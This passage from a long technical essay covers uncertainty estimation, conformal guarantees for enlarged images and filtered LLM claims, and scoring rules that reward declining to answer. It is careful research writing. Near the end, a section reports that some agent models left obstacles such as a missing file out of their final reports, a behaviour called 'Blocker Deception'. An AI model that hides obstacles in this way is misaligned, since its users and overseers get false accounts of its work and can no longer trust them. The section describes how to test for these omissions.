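This is compatible with the confident errors that Li and colleagues found, because the drift is a trend in averages over whole datasets, and average confidence can fall while many individual images still get high confidence. Kang and colleagues also found exceptions, including images altered on purpose to fool the network. They tested classifiers and models that predict numbers, not image generators, so we can't infer from their results what a generator would draw.

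Drifting toward the average can be unsafe. If a program that measures tumors returns the average size for a scan it can't interpret, the number will look plausible.

Anderlini, Chimpoesh and colleagues (2022), in *Generative models uncertainty estimation*, tested generative models using data from LHCb, a particle detector at CERN. They trained the models to simulate how part of the detector responds to particles called pions, but withheld pions from one region of momentum and angle. They divided that region into bands increasingly far from the training data. To estimate uncertainty, they used dropout and an ensemble whose members they pushed to differ from one another.

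For each band, they compared the simulated and real shares of pions that would pass as another kind of particle, using one selection designed to pick out kaons and another for muons. The ranges should have contained the real share in about 68% of cases.

With the muon selection, the real share continued the trend from the training region, and the ranges contained it in most bands. With the kaon selection, the real share fell through the first half of the withheld region and then rose, a reversal that nothing in the training region had indicated. The stated uncertainty grew with distance from the training data, but not enough to cover the real share in the last bands. A tester who checked only the muon selection would have concluded that the ranges were mostly reliable.

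Collecting more data of the same kind can make uncertainty estimates worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In a 2025 experiment, Li and colleagues used a method that considers many plausible versions of a classifier's last layer. As they added training images of aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, these versions became more alike, and the uncertainty estimated from them became less useful for recognising images of anything else. The added images helped determine how to tell the three classes apart but contained no information about other objects.

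### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector that does well in tests can be wrong most of the time in use. Suppose that 1% of the inputs to a hospital system are unfamiliar, and that a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 20% of normal inputs. Out of 10,000 inputs:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfamiliar | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Normal | 1,980 | 7,920 | 9,900 |
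| Total | 2,075 | 7,925 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,075 alarms (4.6%) are correct. Staff who check every alarm will find about 21 normal inputs for each unfamiliar one, and may soon stop checking.

Standard test results hide this problem. Researchers often test detectors on equal numbers of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as Ren and colleagues did. On such a test set, 83% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If its scores for familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC is 0.96, which would look excellent. AUROC doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar inputs are, so it can't show how many alarms will be false.

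For half of its alarms to be correct, the detector would have to flag less than 1% of normal inputs while still catching 95% of unfamiliar ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.998. Raising the threshold of an ordinary detector reduces false alarms but also misses more unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues report average figures for classifiers of 5% of normal images flagged and 33.5% of unfamiliar ones caught. At those rates, about 6% of the alarms would be correct, and the detector would miss two thirds of the unfamiliar inputs.

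The detector in the table is still useful for some purposes. Among the inputs it doesn't flag, only about 1 in 1,600 is unfamiliar, compared with 1 in 100 overall. An easy response to an alarm, such as running a second program, may be worthwhile even if most alarms are false, but calling a radiologist for each one probably isn't. Testers therefore need to estimate how common unfamiliar inputs will be, and they should report the expected number of false alarms per day along with the AUROC.

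### Familiar inputs that lack the answer

Even a perfect out-of-distribution detector would miss many of the invented details described so far, because an input can resemble the training data and still lack the information needed to answer. Many photographs show people in masks, so a masked face need not be unusual, even though the mask hides part of it. "What does this chest X-ray show?" is a routine question, and if the upload failed, a detector for unfamiliar images has no image to score.

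A plain likelihood score can be higher for inputs with less information, as Glow's was. If a hospital used this score to screen X-rays, a blank image might be rated as the one most like the training data. The complexity correction detected single-color images perfectly, but it may miss a slightly blurred X-ray, which is much closer to normal.

Some changes can't be detected from the input because they don't alter it. For example, if someone moves the two-pixel sensor to a place where most edges face the other way, its readings stay the same.

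| | The input contains the answer | The input lacks the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Familiar input** | A full scan of an adult | A masked face, or a routine question whose image is missing |
| **Unfamiliar input** | A full scan of an infant, for a model trained on adults | A scan of an infant that is too short to show the detail in question |

An out-of-distribution score can help separate the rows of this table but not the columns. To separate the columns, a tester has to work out what the instrument recorded or compare the model's answers with and without the image.

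A blurred photograph can be unlike the training data and also lack the information needed to answer. Valdenegro-Toro gives an example in which Claude had to identify the location of a bridge in Kyoto from a photograph. As the photograph became more blurred, Claude's answer changed from the name of the bridge to just Kyoto and eventually to Lake Como in Italy. Its stated confidence stayed between 60 and 90% and didn't indicate which answers were right. Training on more blurred photographs might help with moderate blur, but not once the blur has removed everything that distinguishes Kyoto from Lake Como.

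## Marking which parts of an output to trust

A detector of unfamiliar inputs accepts or rejects a whole image, but a sharpened photograph may be right in most places and wrong in a few. A spread map shows where the model's samples differ, but not how much difference a user should accept. *Conformal prediction* sets this limit using cases with known answers, and its guarantee holds even if the model is poor.

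### Setting a limit from known cases

Suppose a program measures lesions on scans. A tester holds back 99 scans on which radiologists have measured the lesions, runs the program on them and sorts its errors from smallest to largest. If the 90th error is 4 mm, the tester attaches a range of plus or minus 4 mm to every later measurement.

The next patient's error makes 100 errors in all. If that patient is no different from the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The range therefore contains the true size at least 90% of the time. In general, with n calibration cases and an allowed miss rate of α, the tester uses the error in place

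k = (n + 1)(1 − α)

rounded up to a whole number.

This reasoning holds even if the program is inaccurate or its errors don't follow a bell curve, though a bad program will get wide ranges. It does require *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the 100 cases was equally likely, so only chance decided which one came last. Scans drawn at random from one hospital meet this condition, but 99 scans from one scanner followed by one from another do not.

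*Conformal risk control* applies the same idea to the average size of an error instead of the share of misses.

### A mask of trusted pixels

*Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) uses risk control to mark which pixels in an enlarged photograph a user can trust. The method works with any image generator that the tester can run repeatedly, including a commercial one whose workings are secret.

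1. Make an indecision map. Run the model several times on the same small image and compute the variance at each pixel. To keep slightly misplaced edges from dominating the map, pool each pixel with its neighbors and blur the result.
2. Pick a trial threshold t. The trusted pixels are those whose indecision is at most t.
3. Measure the error. Compare each calibration image with the true large image and record the largest error at any trusted pixel. The error measure runs from 0 to 3.
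4. Raise t as far as the error target α allows.
5. Apply the final threshold to new images.

The rule in the fourth step is to choose the largest t for which

(E₁(t) + … + Eₙ(t) + 3) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where Eᵢ(t) is the largest error among the trusted pixels of calibration image i. The 3 stands for the new image. Nobody knows its error, so the formula assumes the worst.

With 299 calibration images and a target of 0.1, the recorded errors can add up to at most 0.1 × 300 − 3 = 27, an average of about 0.09 per image. Suppose the average error is 0.05 at a threshold of 0.01, 0.09 at 0.02 and 0.14 at 0.03. The tester would choose 0.02, the largest of the three thresholds that stays within the limit. With fewer than 29 images, the allowed total is negative, so the method marks no pixels as trusted.

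The guarantee would hold for any indecision map, even a random one, because the threshold depends on measured errors. A poor map only shrinks the trusted area. Using measured errors protects against inventions that appear in every sample, such as the bare chins produced by a generator trained only on clean-shaven men. If enough of the calibration faces have beards, the errors at those pixels lower the threshold until the chin, and nearly everything else, falls outside the trusted area.

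The calibration images have to be new to the model. If it has already trained on some of them, its errors on those will probably be too small and the threshold too high. Adame and colleagues prove that the average error on new images still can't exceed

α × (n + 1) / (n_new + 1)

where n_new is the number of calibration images that did not leak from training. If 100 of the 299 images leaked, the bound loosens from 0.1 to 0.1 × 300 / 200 = 0.15. If 290 leaked, it reaches 3, the largest possible error, and guarantees nothing.

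### How much of the picture remains

Adame and colleagues tested the method on Liu4K, a collection of high-resolution photographs of landscapes, buildings and food, using a diffusion model called SinSR to enlarge them. The measured error stayed just below the target across the range they tried. The size of the trusted area depended heavily on how they defined error.

One definition of error compares colors after blurring both the enlarged image and the original, so a single wrong pixel among many correct ones counts for little. In the other, people mark the places where the enlarged image visibly differs from the original, and the error is 1 at marked pixels and 0 elsewhere. With the human markings, large parts of the example pictures were distrusted even at a fairly loose target of 0.187. The distrusted areas were noticeably smaller with the color measure, even at the stricter target of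 0.1.

The same target means different things under the two measures. With human markings, a target of 0.1 means that on average no more than one image in ten has any marked pixel in its trusted area. With the color measure, every image may have small errors there, as long as the largest error in each image averages at most 0.1 across images. The smaller distrusted area therefore isn't evidence of a better method.

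Adding more blur to the color measure shrank the distrusted area further, which Adame and colleagues count as an improvement. I think the smaller area partly reflects a lower standard. If the comparison used a plain average over 64 by 64 pixels, an invented black spot 10 pixels wide on a white background would change that average by only about 0.02. A user looking for small details would get a large trusted area but no protection against the errors that matter most to them.

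### Failure masks for endoscopy

Surgeons watch enlarged video as they operate, so they can't wait for a slow model to run repeatedly. Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu (2026), in *Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution*, instead train a small network to predict the error at each pixel from the enlarging model's internal features. The small network has 70,000 parameters and adds almost no delay.

The user sets the error that counts as a failure and the share of failing pixels that the mask may miss. A failure could be, for example, a signal-to-noise ratio below 22 decibels at a pixel, which is an error above about 8% of the brightness range. Calibration then finds the highest cutoff on the predicted error that keeps misses within the allowed share.

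The researchers tested this on surgical images enlarged twofold and fourfold, and on noisy diagnostic videos enlarged fourfold. The table shows the results when they allowed the mask to miss 5% of failing pixels. The 26-decibel limit is stricter, allowing an error of about 5% of the brightness range.

| Images | Failures missed, 22 dB | Area masked, 22 dB | Failures missed, 26 dB | Area masked, 26 dB |
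| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surgery, twofold | 5.3% | 4.0% | 5.0% | 7.4% |
| Surgery, fourfold | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.1% | 17.7% |
| Diagnostic video, fourfold | 5.0% | 10.0% | 5.0% | 19.4% |

The masks mostly covered reflections, smoke, badly reconstructed blood vessels and areas the model had made too smooth. When the researchers applied the method of Adame and colleagues with a limit of 22 decibels, it missed almost no failures but masked nearly the whole image. To reduce the masked area to 20% on the diagnostic videos, they had to lower the limit to about 15 decibels, an error of 18% of the brightness range.

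Much of the difference comes from what each method guarantees. Adame and colleagues' method limits the worst error in the trusted area, so one bad pixel can rule out a threshold. The endoscopy mask is allowed to leave one in 20 failing pixels unmarked, and these can all be in the same place. If large reflections make up most of the failures, the mask could miss an entire invented vessel and still meet its target.

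The endoscopy guarantee also treats each failing pixel as a separate case, although neighboring pixels in a video tend to fail together. The surgical test set has 15 videos, and about ten were used for calibration at a time. If each video counted as one case, the correction for the unknown new video would be 1/11, or about 9%. That would take up nearly all of a 10% target and make a 5% target impossible. The measured miss rates are close to their targets, but they are averages over 100 random splits of the same few videos, so they give little information about how much the rate could vary in a new operation.

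### Removing claims from a text

A text consists of separate claims, so a program can keep some and drop others. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, had GPT-4 split its own answers into claims. They scored each claim by sampling five more answers to the same question and counting how many contained it.

For calibration, they checked by hand every claim in 50 answers from each of three datasets. For each answer, they found the lowest score cutoff that leaves only true claims. With 50 cutoffs and a target of 80%, the rule from the lesion example picks the 41st lowest. The program then removes every claim that scores below this cutoff from a new answer, and GPT-4 joins the rest into a text.

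The filter raised the share of biographies without a false claim from about 25% to about 80% and kept about half the claims. For questions that people had typed into Google, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a quarter of the claims. The filtered texts are less detailed. For example, GPT-4 had described Zamfir Ralli-Arbore as a Romanian activist, party politician and historian of the Middle Ages, and the filter kept only his dates, nationality, home region and description as an activist.

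The claims left after filtering may not fit together. If the filter removes the third step of a proof, the fourth may no longer follow from anything. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) therefore requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true. A language model asked to repair the gaps may invent new claims after the check. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids the repair by calibrating how the model samples whole answers. It reports more useful results than filtering, especially where claims depend on each other.

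The same kind of filter works for descriptions of images. *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores claims with CLIP, a separate model that measures how well a text matches a picture. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, instead ask the model that wrote the description whether each claim is true of the image, and use its probability of answering "Yes" as the score. This score is close to P(true), and they report that it separates true from false claims better than CLIP does.

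### Answer sets that allow for unseen answers

For a question with one correct answer, a program can return a set of candidates and guarantee that the correct answer is usually among them. The program can consider every option on a multiple-choice test, but the correct answer to an open question may not appear in any of the model's samples.

*Conformal Prediction Beyond the Seen* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2025) lets a prediction set include the candidate "everything else", which stands for all the answers the model hasn't given. A set that includes it is certain to cover the correct answer but is hardly informative, so the method is designed to include it as rarely as possible.

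To do this, it estimates the *missing mass*, the probability that the next sample would be an answer not seen before. The Good–Turing estimate is N₁/t, where t is the number of samples and N₁ is the number of answers that appeared exactly once. If ten samples contain one answer four times, two answers twice each and two answers once each, the estimate is 2/10, or 20%.

Another sample would lower the missing mass by about 2N₂/t², where N₂ is the number of answers that appeared exactly twice. In the example this is 2 × 2/100, or 4 percentage points. The program keeps sampling as long as the expected drop is large enough to justify another sample, so it draws more samples for the questions where they help. It then uses calibration on questions with known answers to choose which candidates go into the set.

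Noorani and colleagues compared this with two earlier methods, CLM and SCOPE-Gen, after adding the "everything else" option to both. All three methods used the same number of samples on average. The table shows how often each method's sets had to include that option.

| Task | Target coverage | CLM | SCOPE-Gen | Missing-mass method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School math (GSM8K) | 95% | 70% | 61% | 16% |
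| Geometric shapes | 60% | 40% | 38% | 7% |
| Dates | 70% | 32% | 51% | 25% |

The missing-mass method also met its coverage target on all three tasks. The other methods were not designed for the extra option, so the comparison is somewhat unfair.

The missing mass depends on what the model would say, so it can be close to zero when the model keeps repeating the same wrong answer. The coverage guarantee still holds, because calibration uses the true answers. If such errors are common, calibration makes the sets include "everything else" more often. If they are rare, they can be among the misses that a 95% target allows in 5% of cases, and the user sees a confident set containing a single wrong answer.

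*Conf-Gen* (Loaiza-Ganem, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends risk control to other properties of generated output, such as whether an image copies one from the training data or whether a chatbot has asked enough clarifying questions.

### What an average allows

Conformal guarantees hold on average over many cases. If nine images have no error in the trusted area and the tenth has an error of 1, the average is 0.1 and the mask meets a target of 0.1. The tenth image may be the only one that shows a face. A user with one image can't tell from the guarantee whether its trusted area contains errors.

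The average also covers many possible calibration sets, but most testers have only one. When Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their 50 answers into 25 for calibration and 25 for testing, the share of fully correct answers had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. A tester who aims for 80% with so few examples could easily get 70%.

Atabuzzaman and colleagues use a stricter guarantee, which limits the error rate with 90% probability over the choice of calibration set. This requires more data. With 400 calibration images, a threshold passes at a nominal limit of 10% only if the share of false claims in calibration averages below about 4.6%. Because they try up to 20,000 thresholds, the limit they can guarantee is 17%.

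Empty outputs make the average error misleadingly low. Atabuzzaman and colleagues follow the usual convention of counting an answer with no remaining claims as having no errors. A filter that empties 80 of 100 answers therefore meets a 10% target for average error even if half the claims in each of the other 20 are false.

In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested claim filters on models that receive reference texts along with the question. At high factuality targets, the filters removed most of the true claims and often left no claims at all. So Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the share of answers that keep at least one claim, and the accuracy of those answers alone. The equivalent for image masks is to report the trusted area alongside the error. Chen and colleagues also found that a small model trained to judge whether one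 text supports another scored claims at least as well as large language models, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

### When new inputs differ from the calibration set

Even changing a model's settings can break exchangeability. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the models and questions the same and changed only the temperature and the numerical precision, which companies often lower to save memory. They tested eight small language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, with a coverage target of 90%.

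The models answered at a temperature of 0.5 and with 4-bit precision. The answer sets contained the correct option 90.2% of the time when calibration used the same settings, but only 63.9% of the time on average when it used other settings, and 50.8% with the worst choice of settings. The drop was much smaller on some other tests, and the researchers found no simple rule that predicts its size.

Lowering the temperature after calibration can remove the correct option from a prediction set, which includes every option whose probability is above a cutoff. A temperature of 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 100%, so probabilities of 60, 30 and 10% become 78, 20 and 2%. If calibration at a temperature of 1 had put the cutoff at 5%, the third option would drop out of the set, even when it is correct.

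Chen and colleagues found the same weakness in claim filters. When they calibrated on claims written by GPT-4 and applied the filter to another model's claims, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, most clearly in math. It also fell sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding the same proportion of false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee, but the filter then removed every claim from many more answers. Adding too few false claims did not restore it.

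Image masks have a similar weakness. Testers can easily make calibration pairs by shrinking sharp photographs, but real small photographs also contain camera noise and compression artifacts. A threshold calibrated on clean, shrunken images is not guaranteed to work on real ones.

### Repairs and their costs

If a tester knows which settings might be in use, the simplest fix is to calibrate under each one and keep the most cautious threshold. This restored coverage in nearly all of Doula and Mühlhäuser's tests, but it made the answer sets larger. Mixing calibration data from all the settings was not enough, as coverage on MMLU-Pro was only 68.6%.

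When the mix of inputs changes, the tester can weight the calibration cases to match the new mix, as Tibshirani and colleagues proposed in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019). Suppose 270 of 300 calibration scans show adults and 30 show children, but half the new patients are children. Each child's scan gets a weight of 5 and each adult's about 0.56. The 30 scans of children then count as much as the 270 of adults, so the weighted set is only about as informative as 108 equally weighted scans. The tester has to know the new mix, and the relation between scans and anatomy must stay the same. Weighting couldn't help the two-pixel sensor in a place where most edges face the other way, because the readings don't change there.

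A tester can calibrate each group separately so that good results in one group don't offset errors in another, but this requires far more images. With the error measure of Adame and colleagues and a target of 0.1, the average error on 299 calibration images can be as high as 0.09. If the tester divides those images into ten groups, the limit for a group of 30 is only 0.003, and the area marked as trusted in that group's images may almost disappear.

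Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, let the strength of the guarantee vary with the question. An answer to a hard question can keep more of its claims, but with a lower stated probability that they are all true. They also train the scoring function so that the filter removes fewer claims. The user has to decide whether, say, a 60% guarantee is good enough.

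None of these repairs helps with a kind of patient missing from the calibration set. If the set has no infant scans, there are none to weight more heavily and no errors from which to set a threshold for infants.

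## Deciding when a model should decline to answer

A claim filter with a strict target can remove every claim from an answer, which is good if the claims were probably false but wasteful if most of them were true. Whether a model should answer or decline depends on how likely its answer is to be right and how serious an error would be.

### From confidence to a decision

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and an error costs c points. If the answer has probability p of being right, answering earns on average

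p − (1 − p)c

Suppose a test gives 1 point for a correct answer, deducts c points for a wrong one, and gives 0 for declining. An answer with probability p of being right then earns p − (1 − p)c points on average, which is above zero only if p is greater than c/(1 + c). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence t, the tester sets the penalty at t/(1 − t). For t = 0.75, the penalty is 3, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. The preprint by Kalai and colleagues, which proposes this rule for language model tests, lists a penalty of 2 for t = 0.75, but its formula gives 3.

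If wrong answers carry no penalty, the expected score for answering is p, the probability of being correct, which is never less than the 0 points for declining. Even a random guess at a stranger's birthday has a higher expected score than declining, because it is right once in 365 times.

Suppose a well-calibrated model gets 100 questions. It assigns 95% confidence to 40 of its answers, 70% to 30 and 20% to the other 30. The table shows how different policies would score.

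| Policy | Right | Wrong | Score if errors are free | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 | Errors cost 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer everything | 65 | 35 | 65 | 30 | −40 | −250 |
| Answer if at least 70% sure | 59 | 11 | 59 | 48 | 26 | −40 |
| Answer only if 95% sure | 38 | 2 | 38 | 36 | 32 | 20 |
| Decline everything | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model's knowledge is the same in every row, but the best policy changes with the cost of an error.

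The rule works only if the model's confidence is calibrated. If the model is 90% confident in answers that are right 60% of the time, it will answer at a threshold of 0.75 and lose 0.6 points per question on average.

### Why training produces false statements

Language models first learn by imitating a huge collection of text, and later training adjusts their behavior. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage produces some false statements even if every sentence in the collection is true. They show this by comparing the task of producing valid statements with that of recognizing them.

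The recognition test is half valid statements from the training distribution and half errors, drawn at random from all the plausible ones. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a statement if it gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible errors, and rejects it otherwise. Kalai and colleagues prove that

generation error ≥ 2 × recognition error − |V|/|E| − δ

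where |V| is the number of valid statements. δ is a calibration gap, the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the statements it accepts and the share of the training distribution they make up.

One example is a person whose birthday the model has never seen. One date is valid and the other 364 are errors. The model gives each date a probability of 1/365, just below the cutoff of 1/364, so it rejects them all. The true date makes up half the test, so wrongly rejecting it gives a recognition error of 1/2. The model accepts nothing, so δ is 0. The formula then gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random guess is wrong.

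The proof counts the two kinds of recognition mistakes. Each error the model accepts has a probability above 1/|E|, so if the model accepts a tenth of all errors, it must generate errors at least a tenth of the time. If it rejects valid statements that make up 30% of the training distribution, it also puts 30% of its own probability, to within the gap δ, on statements it rejects. Rejected valid statements can account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the 30% goes to errors.

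Ordinary training tends to make δ small. If the model gave too little probability to the statements above the cutoff, scaling those probabilities up would reduce its training loss, so a well-trained model has little of this error left.

A calibrated model can therefore state falsehoods. In the birthday example, δ is 0 and the model is wrong 99.7% of the time. Calibration here refers to how often a model produces each statement, not whether it warns the user. People who write about someone's birthday usually give a date, so a model that imitates them does too. If the model answered "I don't know" instead, its error rate would be zero and δ would rise to 1, its maximum.

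Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations are avoidable, contrary to the common view. A program with a calculator and a list of known answers could reply "I don't know" to everything else and never hallucinate, although it would imitate its training text poorly.

Applying the Good–Turing estimate to the training data links errors to facts seen only once. If such facts make up 20% of 100 million training examples and δ = 0, the theorem guarantees that at least about 18% of answers about birthdays will be wrong. With a million examples, this lower bound falls to about 8% because the correction for chance is larger. Kalai and colleagues also prove that a calibrated model can keep its error rate close to the share of facts seen once, so this share is a good estimate of the lowest error rate such a model can achieve.

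Some errors are better fixed by improving the model than by having it decline to answer. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and found the one D. Declining would be less useful here because the question contains all the information needed to answer it.

### What grading rewards

Later training could teach a model to decline when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues argue that the way benchmarks are usually graded discourages this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave one point for a right answer and none for an error or "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a scale from 1 to 10, but "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

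In a post about the preprint, Kalai and colleagues compare two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two columns apply the scoring rule to their figures.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong | Score if errors cost 1 | Errors cost 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 52% | 22% | 26% | −4 | −56 |
| o4-mini | 1% | 24% | 75% | −51 | −201 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the more cautious model, but it attempted 51 more questions out of every hundred and got only two more right. If a right answer scores one point, o4-mini scores higher overall only when the penalty for an error is less than about 0.04 points. Even the cautious model was wrong on more than half the questions it answered, so if an error lost as many points as a right answer gained, both models would have scored higher by declining every question.

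However, these models were not told about such a penalty, and might have declined more often if they had been. Kalai and colleagues therefore want test instructions to state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers, as some exams do. They want this in the main benchmarks, not only in special hallucination tests, which they expect developers to neglect.

Stating a threshold also lets a tester check whether the model follows it. A model has what Kalai and colleagues call *behavioral calibration* if it answers exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the stated threshold. The tester runs the same questions at several thresholds and measures the accuracy of the answers the model withdraws as the threshold rises. In the earlier example, the model would give 70 answers at a threshold of 0.5 and 40 at 0.75. The 30 it withdrew should be right between 50 and 75% of the time,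 and 70% of them are. Measuring the accuracy of all the answers together is a weaker check, because the original 70 are 84% right and a model that ignored the change to 0.75 would still seem to meet it.

### Objections to the argument

The theorem about the first stage of training is solid, given its assumptions, but the explanation of why hallucinations persist through later training is less solid. The benchmark review shows that developers have an incentive to build models that guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing this incentive causes. An experiment could train copies of one model with different penalties for errors and compare how often they guess.

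Kalai and colleagues argue that web search reduces errors, but that accuracy-only grading still rewards a guess when the search finds nothing useful. Larger models know more, but a small model can find it easier to recognize its limits. In their example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline a question in Māori, while one that knows a little has to judge whether it knows enough to answer.

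It is also debatable which tests should penalize errors. Kalai and colleagues suggest adding thresholds even to SWE-bench, which grades software repairs. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, argues instead that models should never make up facts, but that an attempt that might fail can be useful in a task such as coding. This seems right when a program can check the attempt, because a failed repair then wastes only computing time, but an error can be expensive if the repair goes straight into a working system.

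Sorting responses into right, wrong and "I don't know" also loses information. An answer of "sometime in autumn" to the birthday question would have been true and somewhat useful. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme ignores degrees of uncertainty and treats every error as equally bad. Ideally, they would match the penalty to the real harm, but they consider this impractical because harm depends on the user and the task.

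### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis's AA-Omniscience benchmark penalizes errors. It has 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Its *hallucination rate* is the share of questions a model guessed on out of those it didn't answer correctly.

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts the rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, the setting that allows the most reasoning. The firm's October 2026 article on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon gives rates of 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The effort settings differ, so small gaps between companies mean little, but the setting alone is unlikely to explain a gap between 11% and 50% or more.

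These companies all compete on much the same accuracy-based leaderboards, so grading can't fully explain how much a model guesses, and developers evidently have a choice about it.

A low rate doesn't make a model good, since a program that declined every question would have a rate of zero. On the page listing all its evaluations, Artificial Analysis gives the lowest rate, 1%, to MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. The same page lists Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model, with 67% of answers right at maximum effort.

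The benchmark's main score combines knowledge and caution on a scale from −100 to 100, with no penalty for declining. This range implies that a wrong answer subtracts as much as a right answer adds, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 0.5. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 43, one point behind the leader, GPT-6 Astra. Since it answered 67% of the questions correctly, it must have answered about 24% incorrectly and declined about 9% to get that score. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't answer correctly, was therefore about 73%.

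For a user who needs a threshold of 0.75, the same results would give 67 − 3 × 24 = −5, slightly worse than the score of 0 for declining everything. A hypothetical model that answered half the questions correctly, got a tenth of the rest wrong and declined the others would score 50 − 3 × 5 = 35. A tester should therefore get the shares of right, wrong and declined answers and apply the penalty that suits the intended use, instead of relying on a published ranking.

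### Questions the model should not be able to answer

On ordinary factual questions, a tester can't be sure in advance what a model knows. Another approach is to write questions that it shouldn't be able to answer. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*, published 3,000 of these in September 2026, divided equally into four kinds:

- questions about people or things that the researchers made up
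- questions about events after the model's training data ends
- questions about true but very obscure facts
- questions about a supplied document that omits the answer

The last kind is closest to the masked face, since the model has an input and the input doesn't settle the question.

Each response counts as a decline, a hedge, an unhedged right answer or an unhedged wrong answer. The *restraint* score is the share of responses that decline or hedge, and the *resistance* score is the share that are not unhedged wrong answers. If a model declines 50 questions out of 100, hedges on 10, and answers the rest without hedging, 15 right and 25 wrong, its restraint is 0.60 and its resistance is 0.75. A third score measures whether the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy when it answers.

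The combined score ranged from 0.31 to 0.81 across 14 models. Nearly all of them did very well on a separate test of finding information that was in a document, so the low scorers could extract facts but often failed to notice when facts were missing. Better-calibrated models did not reliably show more restraint, though 14 models are too few to settle whether the two are related.

The researchers turned off web search and excluded every response in which the model used hidden reasoning, so the results may not apply to current models as people usually run them. Spelling out the steps helped DeepSeek-R1 count letters, and it might also help a model detect that a document lacks the answer.

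A model that correctly states an obscure fact gets a lower restraint score than one that declines to answer. Declining every question earns full marks for both restraint and resistance. Scores like these therefore need a matching set of questions that the model should answer. SelfAware, an earlier benchmark by Yin and colleagues that Şenol and colleagues describe, pairs questions that nobody can answer, such as speculative ones, with similar questions that have answers.

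For image tests, too, testers should report how often the model declines with the right image as well as without it. A test in which every image is missing or useless, like the mammography one, would count GPT-5.5's empty replies as caution, although the model also gave many of them when the image was there. For questions about scanned documents, Tripathi and colleagues developed HonestVQA, which aims to match a model's confidence to its accuracy.

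### Missing files and unreported obstacles

A model working as an agent on a long task with files and tools may find halfway through that something it needs is missing. It can finish the rest and report the gap, or hand over the result without mentioning it. In the second case, a user who reads a report on five files has no reason to suspect that the agent could open only four.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes two tests of this kind in which the new models failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests, the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra, according to the summary reproduced in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2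 Astra and Sol* (2026).

The instructions helped, which suggests that the models can often report an obstacle but don't do so by default. Outside Codex, the models don't get these instructions automatically, so users should test for omissions separately. They can do this by deleting one file that the task requires, leaving everything else unchanged and checking whether the final report mentions the missing file.

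An agent can also ask the user for more information. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as filling routine gaps from context and asking a question when the answer could change the outcome. The scoring rule can include this option. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, an error loses 3, and asking a question makes the model 95% sure but subtracts 0.1 points for the user's time. Asking first then scores 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 − 0.1 = 0.70 points on average. Answering immediately is better only if the model is already more than 92.5% sure. For the masked face, asking helps only if the user has another photograph.

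### Training a model to decline

One way to train a model to decline is to use the scoring rule as the reward, but early in training this can teach the model to decline every question. Suppose a model gets 60% of its training questions right but can't yet tell which ones. If a correct answer scores 1 point, an error loses 3 and declining scores 0, the model loses an average of 0.6 points per question by answering, so declining is the quickest way to improve its score. With a penalty of 1 point, answering gains 0.2 points on average, so a developer could start there and raise the penalty as the model learns to recognize its errors.

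Another way is to have the model state its confidence and reward it for accuracy about itself. A standard choice is the *Brier score*, a penalty of

(q − y)²

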